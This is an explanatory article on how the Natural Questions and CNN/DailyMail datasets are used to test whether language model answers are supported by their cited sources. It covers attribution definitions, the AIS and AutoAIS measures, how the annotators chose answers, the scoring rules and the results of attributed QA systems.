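# Natural Questions and CNN/DailyMail as tests of whether language model answers are supported by their sources

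## What it means for an answer to have a source

Natural Questions is a dataset of questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia page on which human annotators looked for the answer. Google researchers released it in 2019 to train and test programs that answer questions. Where the page answered the question, annotators marked a long answer, which is the paragraph, table or list that holds everything needed to infer the answer. If they could, they also gave a short answer, which is either words from the long answer or a yes or no.

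CNN/DailyMail is a dataset of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each paired with the bullet-point highlights that the outlet published alongside it. Researchers use these highlights as reference summaries when they train or test summarisation programs.

Neither dataset was designed to test citations, but researchers use both to study source attribution. This means linking a statement written by a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to the text that supports it or to the text that caused the model to write it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research communities had been using "attribution" for these different relations. Researchers working on citations meant support, and those tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data meant cause.

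### Support and truth

Worledge and colleagues argue for attaching sources to answers. They give the examples of a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract and needs to know that the clauses follow local law, and a clinician who asks a medical question and needs to see the evidence behind the reply. The need is just as clear with everyday questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers the replies to 22 questions. Many were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The chatbots were also inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. A reader who sees only the answer has little chance of knowing whether it is accurate or out of date.

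Few readers seem likely to check an answer against its source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey, run by Ipsos for a publishers' association, in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. Publishers have an interest in that figure, and it is based on what people said they would do. Still, it suggests that most readers won't find out if a cited page fails to support an answer, so researchers have reason to measure support before the answer reaches them.

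An answer can be supported by a text and still be false, because the text can be wrong. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) avoid the term "fact-checking" for *RARR*, their system that looks for web evidence for a model's output and edits the output to fit, because attribution does not entail correctness. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that chatbots have given propaganda as a source, though Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. A source can also be poor without being false. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example of an answer about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the statement, and the physics is correct, but a physics book would have been a better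 source.

Some researchers measure support rather than truth because, as Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) argue in *Attributed Question Answering*, judging whether a claim is factual is extremely hard for all but the simplest claims. They point out that many questions have several valid answers that differ in nuance. Showing readers the source lets them judge its trustworthiness for themselves.

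### Corroborative and contributive attribution

An invented example helps distinguish the two relations. Someone asks a model when Ostrey Bridge opened and gives it a short page: "Work on Ostrey Bridge began in 1931. The bridge opened to traffic in 1934. Trams crossed it until 1952." The model answers "1934".

Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the statement, whether or not the model used it. Contributive attribution identifies the source that caused the model to write the statement, even if that source doesn't support it. If the model took the date from the sentence about the opening, that sentence is the answer's source in both senses.

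Worledge and colleagues put both kinds into one formula. Let Z be the set of pieces of output that need a source, D the pool of candidate sources, v a function that scores how well a source s fits a piece of output z, and α a cut-off. The attributions are then

A(Z, D, v, α) = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}.

The kind of attribution depends on how v is defined. For corroborative attribution, v is 1 if s corroborates z and 0 otherwise, and "corroborates" can mean that the source contains the same words, paraphrases the statement, or implies it. For contributive attribution, v is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much s mattered to one particular model, compared with the same model trained without s. Under this definition, only training documents can be contributive sources. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to text that the user supplies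 with the question. If a sentence in that text led to the answer, deleting it should substantially change how likely the model is to give that answer. This test takes much less computation because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

Suppose the model instead replies "1934, to a design by Ada Voss". The page contains nothing about a designer, so that part of the answer is unsupported, even if Voss did design the bridge.

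Suppose instead that the model replies "1934" because it saw the date in training, and makes no use of the page. The answer then comes from its parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training rather than what it reads in its input. The model would give the same answer if the page were deleted. The sentence about the opening is still a corroborative source, and a reader who checks it will find that it supports the answer. But if an editor corrected the date on the page to 1935, a model that relied on the page would answer 1935, while a model that relied on memory would still answer 1934, perhaps with a link to the corrected page.

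Finally, suppose the model answers "1931" because it mistook the year work started for the year of the opening. The sentence about the start of the work caused this answer but does not support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to show why contributive attribution is useful. A search for supporting text might find nothing, while a search for the cause would find the sentence that the model misread.

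Whether a source supports an answer is separate from whether the answer is true. If a page gives 1934 as the year a bridge opened, but the bridge actually opened in 1935, then "1934" is supported but false, and "1935" is true but unsupported.

The two kinds of attribution also require different evidence. A rater can decide whether the page supports "1934" by reading the page and the answer, no matter which model or person wrote the answer. Reading them won't reveal what caused a particular model to give that answer on a particular occasion. To find that out, someone has to change the input or the training data and see whether the output changes.

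### Rating support by hand

The usual standard for human judgements of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They named it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence s meets the standard when four conditions hold:

- the system supplies, along with s, one or more parts P of some body of text;
- s is interpretable in its context;
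- the meaning of s in that context amounts to a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that someone can understand knowing only the time at which it was uttered;
- a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s".

The conditions about context are needed because answers depend on what came before them. In the paper's example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". Raters can't check that sentence by itself, so they have to judge the full claim it makes in context, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968 supports this, although it does not state his age at the release. AIS therefore allows some inference, and how much is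 partly a matter of judgement. Another of the paper's examples adds up the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a rater must already know that these three films make up the trilogy, and must assume that the claim is about the cinema versions.

In practice, raters answer two yes-or-no questions. The first is about interpretability, and for summaries it is worded "Is all of the information relayed by the system summary interpretable to you?" Raters answer it before they see the source, because people who can see the source are tempted to use it to fill in what an unclear sentence leaves out. If they answer yes, they then see the source and judge whether it fully supports all of the information in the output. They answer no if the wording is misleading, context is missing or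 a detail is even slightly altered. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and used the majority answer.

Under these rules, the whole answer "1934, to a design by Ada Voss" fails even though the date is correct. The misread "1931" also fails. The "1934" that came from memory passes because AIS tests corroborative attribution, which is whether the page supports the answer. Raters see only the answer and the page, so they cannot tell where the model got it.

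### Entailment models and AutoAIS

Getting five human readings of each answer is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an entailment model instead. This is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. (The task is also called natural language inference, or NLI.) To test whether a source supports an answer, researchers use the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. With the Ostrey page as the premise, "the bridge opened in 1934" follows, "the bridge opened in 1931" contradicts it, and "Ada Voss designed the bridge" does neither. Only an answer that follows counts as supported. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) compare many automatic checks of this sort and apply this rule regardless of whether the answer is correct in the real world.

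AutoAIS is an entailment model standing in for the human AIS rating. In the version that Gao and colleagues define, the score for a text y with a set of evidence snippets A is

Attr_auto(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ max over snippets e in A of NLI(e, s) ],

where NLI(e, s) is the probability the classifier assigns to s following from e. Each sentence gets the score of its best snippet, and the text gets the mean. A two-sentence answer whose sentences score 0.9 and 0.1 comes out at 0.5, where a strict human rating of the whole answer would simply be a fail. Bohnet and colleagues, who work with short answers and a single cited passage, count any score of 0.5 or more as a pass. They recommend AutoAIS for comparing whole systems and advise caution about its verdict on any one answer.

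That caution is justified, because Honovich and colleagues found subtle errors that all of the best automatic checks had missed. In one case, the source described "philately" as the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin, but the text being checked called "philately" itself a French word that Herpin coined. The checks were also less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 words, which matters for news articles. More recently, *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared entailment scores with human ratings on 51 clinical-trial summaries written by language models. The best score had a correlation of only 0.30 with human judgements of faithfulness, and agreement was weakest on unsupported claims, which are the most important errors to catch. The sample is small, but plausible inventions can be especially harmful in medical text.

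Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between an AutoAIS score and human ratings of the citations for single statements. Part of the disagreement arises because their raters graded citations from 1 to 5 and considered credibility and redundancy as well as support. Even an entailment model that judged support perfectly would have disagreed with them about the film script.

An output can also score high on support and still be useless. Gao and colleagues note that a system could reach 100% by discarding its answer and copying out any document it had retrieved, since every text supports itself. Measures of support should therefore be paired with a measure of whether the output does what the user asked for.

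### Where the page comes from

An answer can depend on a page only if the model can read that page when it answers. Bohnet and colleagues distinguish three set-ups. In reading comprehension, the model receives the question together with a passage, as in the Ostrey example. In open-domain question answering, it receives only the question, and the system must find evidence in a large body of text, typically by retrieving some passages and then reading them. In closed-book question answering, the model has no text to consult and answers from parametric memory.

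A supplied or retrieved page may cause the answer, but models sometimes ignore the documents they retrieve, add to them, or contradict them. A system can also add a citation to a closed-book answer by searching for a supporting passage afterwards. That passage may corroborate the answer as well as any other, but it cannot have caused it, because the model wrote the answer before the search.

### What an experiment borrows from a dataset

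"Tested on Natural Questions" can describe quite different experiments, because researchers can use up to three parts of a dataset. These are the inputs (the questions to ask or the articles to summarise), the gold answers (the answers that human annotators marked as correct, against which researchers score a system), and the gold evidence (the passages that annotators marked as support). Natural Questions has all three, with the short answer as gold answer and the long answer as gold evidence. CNN/DailyMail has articles as inputs and highlights that serve as gold answers, but it has no gold evidence because nobody marked which sentences of an article support each highlight.

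Gao and colleagues took only the questions from Natural Questions. They had two language models write long replies and judged those replies against evidence from a web search, so the annotators' work on Wikipedia did not affect the score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise used the articles from CNN/DailyMail but not the highlights. They asked models to summarise the articles and studied which sentences the summaries depended on. Bohnet and colleagues used both questions and gold answers from Natural Questions, but had human raters judge support by reading the paragraph each system cited.

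There were good reasons not to rely on the gold evidence. Natural Questions marks a single long answer per question, but several Wikipedia paragraphs may support the same answer. A later project, KILT, paid people to look for more and raised the average from 1 supporting passage per question-and-answer pair to 1.57. An experiment that accepts only the marked passage will count a system as wrong for citing another paragraph that supports the answer equally well.

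## How Natural Questions annotators chose answers on Wikipedia pages

Natural Questions marks only one passage per question because of which page the annotators saw and what Google's researchers told them to look for on it. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *Natural Questions*, and one of their examples, the query "who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo", illustrates each stage.

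### From query to page

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started with queries of at least eight words that several people had typed into Google within a short period. They preferred longer queries because these tend to be more complex and so harder for a program to answer. To weed out searches that were not questions, they kept only queries that fitted one of five grammatical patterns. The Tokyo query, which has exactly eight words, fits the pattern of "who" followed directly by a verb other than "be". Another pattern covers queries such as "where does the nature conservancy get its funding", and the looser patterns let in some queries with no question word, such as "american comedian on have i got news for you". The researchers checked by hand and found that the patterns accepted most questions except those beginning with "how to". Scores on Natural Questions therefore measure performance on fairly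 long factual questions, with few requests for instructions.

Next, the researchers ran each query through Google's search engine. If a Wikipedia page was in the top five results, they paired the query with the highest-ranked one, and otherwise they dropped the query. The Tokyo query got a good match, the page "Tokyo Imperial Palace", but some other queries got worse ones. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, found that the search had matched a question about when the Salvation Army came to Australia with a page about the Safe Schools Coalition Australia.

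Annotators had to work with the page the search returned. Google distributes that page's HTML with the dataset, so the gold evidence still matches the text the annotators saw, even if editors have since changed the live article.

### The annotator's three decisions

A pool of about 50 people did the annotation. One person took each item through three steps, which lasted 80 seconds on average.

Before seeing the page, the annotator read the question and judged it good or bad. A good question asks for a fact and can be answered with an entity (such as a person or place) or an explanation. A bad question is ambiguous or incomprehensible, asks for an opinion, depends on a clearly false assumption, or does not clearly ask for facts.

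The annotator then saw the page and looked for a long answer, which was a single HTML element (a paragraph, table, list or list item) from which a reader could infer the complete answer. For the Tokyo query, the annotator chose the article's opening paragraph, which describes the palace as the emperor's main residence and mentions the imperial family's private homes among the buildings in the grounds. If no single element had been enough, the annotator would have marked "no answer".

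Last, the annotator chose a short answer from inside the long one, as the task required, in this case "The Imperial Family". Some questions have a long answer but no short one. For a query about why Queen Elizabeth signed her name "Elizabeth R", the annotator marked a paragraph explaining that the R stands for *Regina*, but found no suitable shorter answer. For "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", the annotator marked a paragraph about how the setting disables telephony and gave the short answer "no", which a reader has to infer from the paragraph.

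In the training data, annotators marked 14% of items as bad questions at the first step and found no answer on the page for another 37% at the second. The remaining 49% have a long answer. Of all items, 35% also have a short answer in words from the page, 1% also have a yes or no answer, and 13% have only the long answer. Of the long answers, 73% are paragraphs, 19% are tables, and the rest are lists, list items and table rows.

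The public release contains 307,373 training examples, each annotated by one person, and 7,830 development examples, each annotated by five. Researchers use the development examples to check a system while building it. Google kept back another 7,842 examples, also with five annotations each, as a test set. No two questions have exactly the same wording, but many share a page. Of the articles paired with development questions, 79% also appear in the training data. A program can therefore score some points by copying whatever annotators most often marked on the same page in training.

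Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019), in *Natural Questions*, the blog post that announced the dataset, wrote that annotators read through an entire page as if the question were their own. But the average time of 80 seconds suggests that they rarely read every word. The average page has about 4,700 words in the filtered version of the dataset that *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) uses to test citations in long documents. Annotators must often have skimmed, or stopped once they found an acceptable answer. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, counted an average of about 131 paragraphs per page and observed that annotators missed answers more often when they had to skim long pages.

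### The earliest box and the smallest box

The instructions encouraged annotators to stop early by telling them to select the earliest element, or "bounding box", with enough information for a reader to infer the complete answer. In a later passage, Kwiatkowski and colleagues give a separate rule, based on size, describing the long answer as the smallest box that contains all the required information.

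When the answer appears in separate places on a page, "earliest" means that the annotator marks the first. Suppose that a longer article about the invented Ostrey Bridge gives the opening date in its third, seventh and twelfth paragraphs. The annotator marks the third and has no reason to look for the others or record that they exist.

When one candidate box sits inside another, annotators choose the smallest one that contains everything a reader needs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, illustrates the format with a made-up record for the question "who founded google". Its page has a paragraph that gives the year Google was founded and then lists the founders as "Larry" and "Sergey". There are four candidate boxes: the whole paragraph, the list inside it, and each of the two list items. Each item names only one founder. The list names both but has no information about what they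 did. Only the whole paragraph has everything a reader needs, so it is the long answer, and the two names are the short answers.

The rules can conflict. If the third paragraph of the Ostrey article has 200 words and the twelfth has one sentence, the third is the "earliest" but the twelfth is the "smallest". Annotators were probably meant to go to the first place that answered the question and choose the smallest sufficient box there. A footnote in the paper supports this reading, since it explains that the "earliest" instruction was for pages where the answer occurs more than once.

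Under either rule, valid passages elsewhere on the page stay unmarked, and researchers who use the annotations have to work around this. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, tested re-rankers, which are programs that sort passages by how well they match a query. To avoid penalising a re-ranker for choosing a valid but unmarked passage, they cut off each page after the passage the annotator marked. If the annotator chose the earliest sufficient passage, no earlier passage answers the question, so the marked passage is the only correct choice left.

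The cut left an average of 16 passages per question. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked the gold passage first for 85% of the questions, compared with 46% for BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. But the cut also removed all the wrong passages from the rest of the page, which made the task easier than searching the whole article.

### Why half of the questions have no answer

Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the 51% of questions without a long answer because they see deciding whether to answer as a core part of the task. But a source may still support an answer to a question marked "no answer". The annotator may have rejected the question, or the page may contain the necessary information but not all in one box.

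Asai and Choi examined 450 development questions that the annotators had unanimously left unanswered. They searched the web for answers and sorted the questions by the reason each had been left unanswered.

| Why annotators marked no answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question was unclear, ambiguous or subjective | 38% | "the judds love can build a bridge album" |
| The question had a short factual answer, but the page lacked it | 25% | "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" |
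| The question needed a longer explanation that no single paragraph gave | 20% | How a Bernese mountain dog differs from a Swiss one |
| The annotators missed an answer on the page | 8% | "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" |
| The answer required combining several paragraphs or articles | 6% | "how many states in india have at least one international border" |
| The question had a false premise | 3% | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" |

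Many of these questions have answers elsewhere. When the page lacked a short factual answer, Asai and Choi found about three-quarters of the answers on websites outside Wikipedia and 22% on a different Wikipedia page. A system with web access could answer such questions and cite good sources, even though the gold label is "no answer".

Someone could answer the question about Indian states by combining several passages, and an AIS rater could accept those passages together as the source. Natural Questions has no way to record an answer drawn from several passages. A system that worked out the right number and cited every passage it needed would still be marked wrong, because the only response scored as correct is to return nothing.

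Kim and colleagues studied 100 unanswerable questions that begin with words such as "who" or "what", and traced 30% of them to an assumption that the page did not confirm. One user asked for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars is not publicly traded and so has none. Asai and Choi attribute only 3% to false premises. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Asai and Choi counted premises that were false, while Kim and colleagues counted any premise that they could not verify from the page. For example, they included a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, even though somebody may well sell them.

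Both studies found that annotators had missed an answer on 8% of the questions examined. Kim and colleagues also chose only questions on which all five annotators had marked no answer, so even a unanimous "no answer" is weak evidence that a page contains no support. Asai and Choi found that a model sometimes located the missed answer and lost credit for it.

### How often the marked answers are right

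To check the answers that annotators marked, Kwiatkowski and colleagues randomly sampled 139 items with a long answer. Four experts judged each item from the question and the marked passage, first separately and then together until they reached a consensus. They graded an answer "correct" if it was right beyond a reasonable doubt, "correct (but debatable)" if it could satisfy a reasonable person but leave room for reasonable doubt, and "wrong" if there was no convincing evidence that it was correct.

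One debatable item is the question "who was the first person to see earth from space". The annotator marked a paragraph about Yuri Gagarin, the first human to travel into outer space. The experts thought it likely that Gagarin was also the first to see Earth from there, but they noted that his spacecraft might not have had a window. One wrong answer was marked for the question "what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz". In the marked paragraph, a witch advises Dorothy to ask the wizard for help getting home, but the paragraph ends as Dorothy sets out, so a reader has to infer what she asked him.

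The experts graded 59% of long answers correct, 31% debatable and 10% wrong. For short answers, the figures were 51%, 33% and 16%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count debatable answers as correct, which gives the dataset a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones.

That is reasonable for a dataset meant to train useful question-answering programs, since most people who ask about the first view of Earth would be happy to read about Gagarin. But it is too generous for a test of support. AIS requires full support, so some raters would probably reject the Gagarin paragraph. If all debatable passages failed, only 59% of the gold evidence in the sample would pass.

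The experts were the paper's first four authors and had written the annotation guidelines, so they knew the rules well but were not independent judges. The sample was also small. With 139 items, an observed error rate of 10% for long answers is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 16%.

### What 25 people marked

Two annotators can choose different answers that are both right. To measure this variation, Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 24 more annotations for each of the 139 items, bringing the total to 25 per item.

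On the Tokyo query, 23 of the 25 annotators found a long answer, and 21 of them chose the same opening paragraph. They agreed far less on the short answer. Of the 22 who gave one, only three chose "The Imperial Family". The paragraph also mentions the emperor, so some of the others may have chosen the mention of him instead.

Annotators disagree more often about whether a page has an answer at all. For "when are hops added to the brewing process", 13 of the 25 annotators marked a long answer, and only four chose the paragraph about boiling that the experts judged debatable. The experts were more likely to judge an original answer wrong when few annotators had marked any answer. When at least 40% had marked one, the experts judged 114 of 122 original answers correct or debatable. Below 40%, they judged more than a third of the 17 original answers wrong.

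The question "name the substance used to make the filament of bulb" is the clearest case of one page having several valid passages. Annotators marked seven passages about tungsten filaments in the article on incandescent light bulbs. They were all told to choose the earliest valid passage, but they disagreed about whether an early mention was enough to answer the question.

Short answers varied most for the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", to which annotators gave 11 different correct answers. Fourteen annotators chose all or part of the phrase "to the lungs". Six of them marked the whole phrase, four marked "the lungs" and four marked "lungs". Another six annotators wanted more detail and marked longer phrases about the valve and the pulmonary arteries. The remaining five decided there was no adequate short answer.

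These are extreme cases. Across the sample, the most popular long answer for each question accounts for 83% of all long-answer annotations, and the top two account for 96%. The most popular short answer accounts for only 64%. Most pages may still contain more than two passages that support the answer, because annotators who followed the instruction to choose the earliest sufficient passage would agree on it however many others came later. Finding the later passages requires a separate search, like the one KILT's annotators made.

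### The five-annotator scoring rule

Kwiatkowski and colleagues use the five annotations on each development and test question to score a system. If at least two of the five annotators marked a long answer, the system must return a passage that at least one of them chose. If fewer than two did, it must return nothing.

In symbols, let a = (a₁, …, a₅) be the five annotations, each of which is either a passage or "none". Let g(a) be the number that are not "none", and let l be the system's output. The score h is then

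- h(a, l) = 1 if g(a) ≥ 2, l is a passage, and l = aⱼ for at least one j;
- h(a, l) = 1 if g(a) < 2 and l is "none";
- h(a, l) = 0 otherwise.

The long article about Ostrey Bridge gives the opening date in paragraphs P3, P7 and P12. If the five annotations are P3, P3, P7, none and none, three people have marked a passage, which is above the threshold of two, so the system has to answer. It scores 1 for returning either P3 or P7, although only one person chose P7. It scores 0 for returning nothing, even though two of the five people marked no passage.

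A system that picks P12 also scores 0, but only because none of these five annotators marked that paragraph. It states the opening date, and an AIS rater who read it would accept it as support. According to the documentation of a scoring script from PrimeQA, a question-answering toolkit, a predicted passage must also match one of the annotators' passages exactly, so a larger box with P3 inside it would fail.

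The threshold can also exclude an annotator's valid choice. If one annotator chose P3 and the other four marked "none", a system that returned P3 would score 0, because one vote is not enough to make the question answerable.

The same method applies to short answers, where exact boundaries matter even more. For the question about the right ventricle, "lungs" and "to the lungs" count as different answers, and a system gets credit for whichever the five annotators happened to choose.

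### Precision, recall and F1

A system could avoid many mistakes by answering only the easiest questions, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues report precision and recall alongside accuracy. Precision is the share of the answers a system returns that are correct. Recall is the share of answerable questions, meaning those on which at least two annotators marked an answer, that the system gets right. F1 is their harmonic mean:

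F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, suppose 60 of 100 questions are answerable. A system returns 50 passages, of which 40 match an annotator's choice. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, its recall is 40/60, or about 67%, and its F1 is about 73%. Returning nothing for an unanswerable question does not count as a match, but it avoids a wrong answer that would lower precision.

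A single human annotator scores about the same as this hypothetical system. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also built a "super-annotator" by pooling 20 of the 25 annotations on each question and scoring the result against the other five. The super-annotator returns the most frequently chosen passage if at least eight of the 20 annotators marked a passage, and returns nothing otherwise. A program at the other extreme ignores the question and always picks the first paragraph of the page.

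| | Long answer: precision | Long answer: recall | Long answer: F1 | Short answer: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first paragraph | 22.2 | 37.8 | 27.8 | – |
| Single annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Super-annotator | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.7 |

The first-paragraph program has surprisingly high recall because at least one annotator marked the opening paragraph for more than a third of answerable questions, as with the Tokyo query. Wikipedia articles usually open with a summary, and the "earliest" rule also favours the opening paragraph. A system that tends to cite the top of the page will therefore earn some credit even if it has not understood the question.

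A single annotator scores well below the super-annotator, but not necessarily because of careless reading. Suppose that 40% of annotators would mark a passage and the other 60% would mark nothing. The chance that at least two out of five random annotators mark it is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or about 66%. A system that always returns the passage will therefore be right about 66% of the time. A random annotator, who returns it only 40% of the time, will be right about 47% of the time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that when there is only one candidate passage, as here, the best policy is to return it whenever at least 31% of annotators would mark it.

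A program can therefore beat a person under this rule by learning what annotators tend to do. The best program in the original paper scored far below the single annotator, with an F1 of 54.8 on long answers. Asai and Choi report that within about two years, a language model called ETC had reached 75.8, slightly above the annotator. On short answers it scored 57.4, almost the same as the annotator.

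Asai and Choi then gave ETC advance information on whether each question had a short answer, only a long answer or no answer. Its long-answer F1 rose to 84.6, close to the super-annotator's 87.2. Most of its lost points had come from misjudging whether to answer, rather than from choosing the wrong part of the page. In another of their experiments, a classifier given only the question correctly predicted whether it was answerable 73% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. The wording of vague queries and requests for "top 10" lists, for example, suggests that they are unanswerable.

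### What a match with the long answer measures

A system that matches the gold evidence has found one sufficient passage on a page it was given. It did not have to find the page, as it would in the open version of the task, or choose between pages that disagree. Experiments that cut the page down to a few paragraphs remove much of the remaining search. A match also does not show whether the passage caused the answer.

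Annotators saw each passage in its place on the page, so a passage they judged sufficient may not be sufficient on its own. A paragraph that begins "It opened in 1934" answers the Ostrey question only for a reader who knows what "it" is. *DAPR* (2023), a benchmark for finding passages within long documents, traced 53.5% of the retrieval errors it examined on Natural Questions to missing context of this kind, such as a pronoun that referred to something earlier on the page or a topic that only the title revealed. Hagström and colleagues found that adding the page title to each passage raised one re-ranker's success rate from 68% to 78%, although GPT-4o stayed at 85%. Someone who cites a long answer should therefore show the page title with it, because readers may otherwise be unable to tell that it supports the answer.

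The gold evidence can also be factually wrong, because annotators looked for an answer on the page without checking the page against other sources. Hagström and colleagues reproduce the gold passage for a question about when Hyderabad became part of India. The passage dates the state's formation to after its accession on 24 November 1949, but gives its years of existence as 1948 to 1956. These statements can't both be right, but a system that returns the passage gets full marks.

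## Attributed QA: judging answers by the passage they cite

The annotators of Natural Questions worked from one Wikipedia page per question, and the first systems tested on the dataset received the same page. People who ask a chatbot a question rarely give it a page, so the system must find its own evidence or answer without any. To study this, researchers kept the questions and short answers from Natural Questions and dropped the pages. They then needed a new way to judge the sources a system found, and in 2022 Bohnet and colleagues proposed attributed question answering, or attributed QA.

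### The open version of Natural Questions

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) made the open version of Natural Questions in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They kept only questions with a short answer and removed the Wikipedia page that came with each one. They also discarded answers longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words), because long answers tend to read like extracts from a particular page. Each item is a question with a set of acceptable answers. There are 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. Google keeps its own test set private, so the test questions come from the original development set.

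Every question in the open version of Natural Questions has an answer, so a system no longer has to decide whether to give one, and it can draw evidence from any source. Lee and colleagues trained a program called ORQA to search a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, split into just over 13 million blocks of text. They scored it by exact match, the share of answers identical to an accepted answer after light normalisation such as ignoring capital letters. ORQA scored 33.3% on the test questions, compared with 26.5% for a similar program that used BM25 keyword search.

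Exact match does not check where an answer came from. Lee and colleagues give the example "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", whose accepted answer is "seven". One Wikipedia passage says Alabama has seven congressional districts, and another says it is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. A program that took "seven" from the passage about tax would still get full marks.

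One of ORQA's successes has a milder form of this problem. Asked when Germany got a permanent seat on the council of the League of Nations, ORQA gave the accepted answer, "1926", which it took from a passage about Germany's admission to the League that September. The text that Lee and colleagues quote doesn't mention a permanent seat, so a strict rater would probably reject it as support.

### An answer and a pointer

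In attributed QA, a system g receives a question x and returns a pair, g(x) = (a, c). Here a is the answer and c points to one item in a fixed collection of texts. Bohnet and colleagues used the paragraphs of Wikipedia as of 13 October 2021. Five trained raters judge each answer against its cited paragraph, using the two AIS questions. The system's score on n questions is

AIS = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ, g(xᵢ), rᵢ),

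where rᵢ is the group of raters for question i, and h is 1 if most of them accept the answer with its paragraph and 0 otherwise.

This removes the penalty for citing a valid passage that no annotator marked. A system that cites the twelfth paragraph of the invented article on Ostrey Bridge, or a paragraph from another article, gets full credit if the raters agree that the paragraph supports the answer.

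Rating by hand is expensive, so Bohnet and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of the original development set questions that were kept in the open version. They also computed AutoAIS and exact match for each system.

### Three ways to produce a cited answer

Bohnet and colleagues compared three designs. One of them, retrieve-then-read, uses the question to search for passages and then writes an answer from what it finds. The best retrieve-then-read system retrieved 50 passages, reranked them, and gave only the top passage to the model that wrote the answer.

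A post-hoc retrieval system answers first and then searches for a supporting passage. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, answered from parametric memory when prompted with 64 example questions and their answers. Raters could accept the passage found afterwards even though it had played no part in the answer. The "low-resource" version drew its examples from a fixed set of 64 and used BM25 for the search, so it needed very little training data.

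In the LLM-as-retriever design, PaLM wrote the answer and the URL of a Wikipedia page without searching, and BM25 then picked a paragraph from that page.

| System | Exact match | AutoAIS | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best retrieve-then-read | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 ± 1.5 |
| The same design, passage chosen by AutoAIS | 53.3 | – | 71.4 ± 1.4 |
| Best post-hoc retrieval | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 ± 1.5 |
| The same design, passage chosen by AutoAIS | 49.5 | – | 59.0 ± 1.5 |
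| Low-resource post-hoc retrieval | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 ± 1.6 |
| LLM-as-retriever | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 ± 1.6 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. These systems date from 2022 and are far weaker than current ones, but the table still shows how the three measures relate. Excluding the two rows where AutoAIS chose the passage, the system with the most exact matches had the lowest AIS. The retrieve-then-read system had the highest AIS even though its largest model had only about 3 billion parameters, but the system was trained on the full Natural Questions training set.

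In retrieve-then-read systems, AIS depends heavily on the choice of passage. When the answering model read all 50 passages, its exact match was 53.3%. The same answers had an AIS of 51.0 when the system cited the top-ranked passage and 63.3 when it cited the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. When the model read only the top-ranked passage, exact match fell to 41.1% but AIS reached 65.5. A single passage often lacks the accepted answer, but a model that has read only that passage is more likely to give an answer it supports.

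### When exact match and support disagree

Bohnet and colleagues found several reasons why supported answers failed exact match. Some differed from the accepted answer only in form. For example, a system asked who voices Marge in *The Simpsons* replied "Julie Kavner" and cited a passage that says so, but the only accepted answer was "Julie Deborah Kavner".

Other questions have more than one valid answer. For "where did the tea come from in the boston tea party", the accepted answers were England and the East India Company. A system answered "China" and cited a passage about a law that let the company sell tea from China in the American colonies. The question could refer to the country that grew the tea or the company that shipped it, and the annotators had thought of the shipper.

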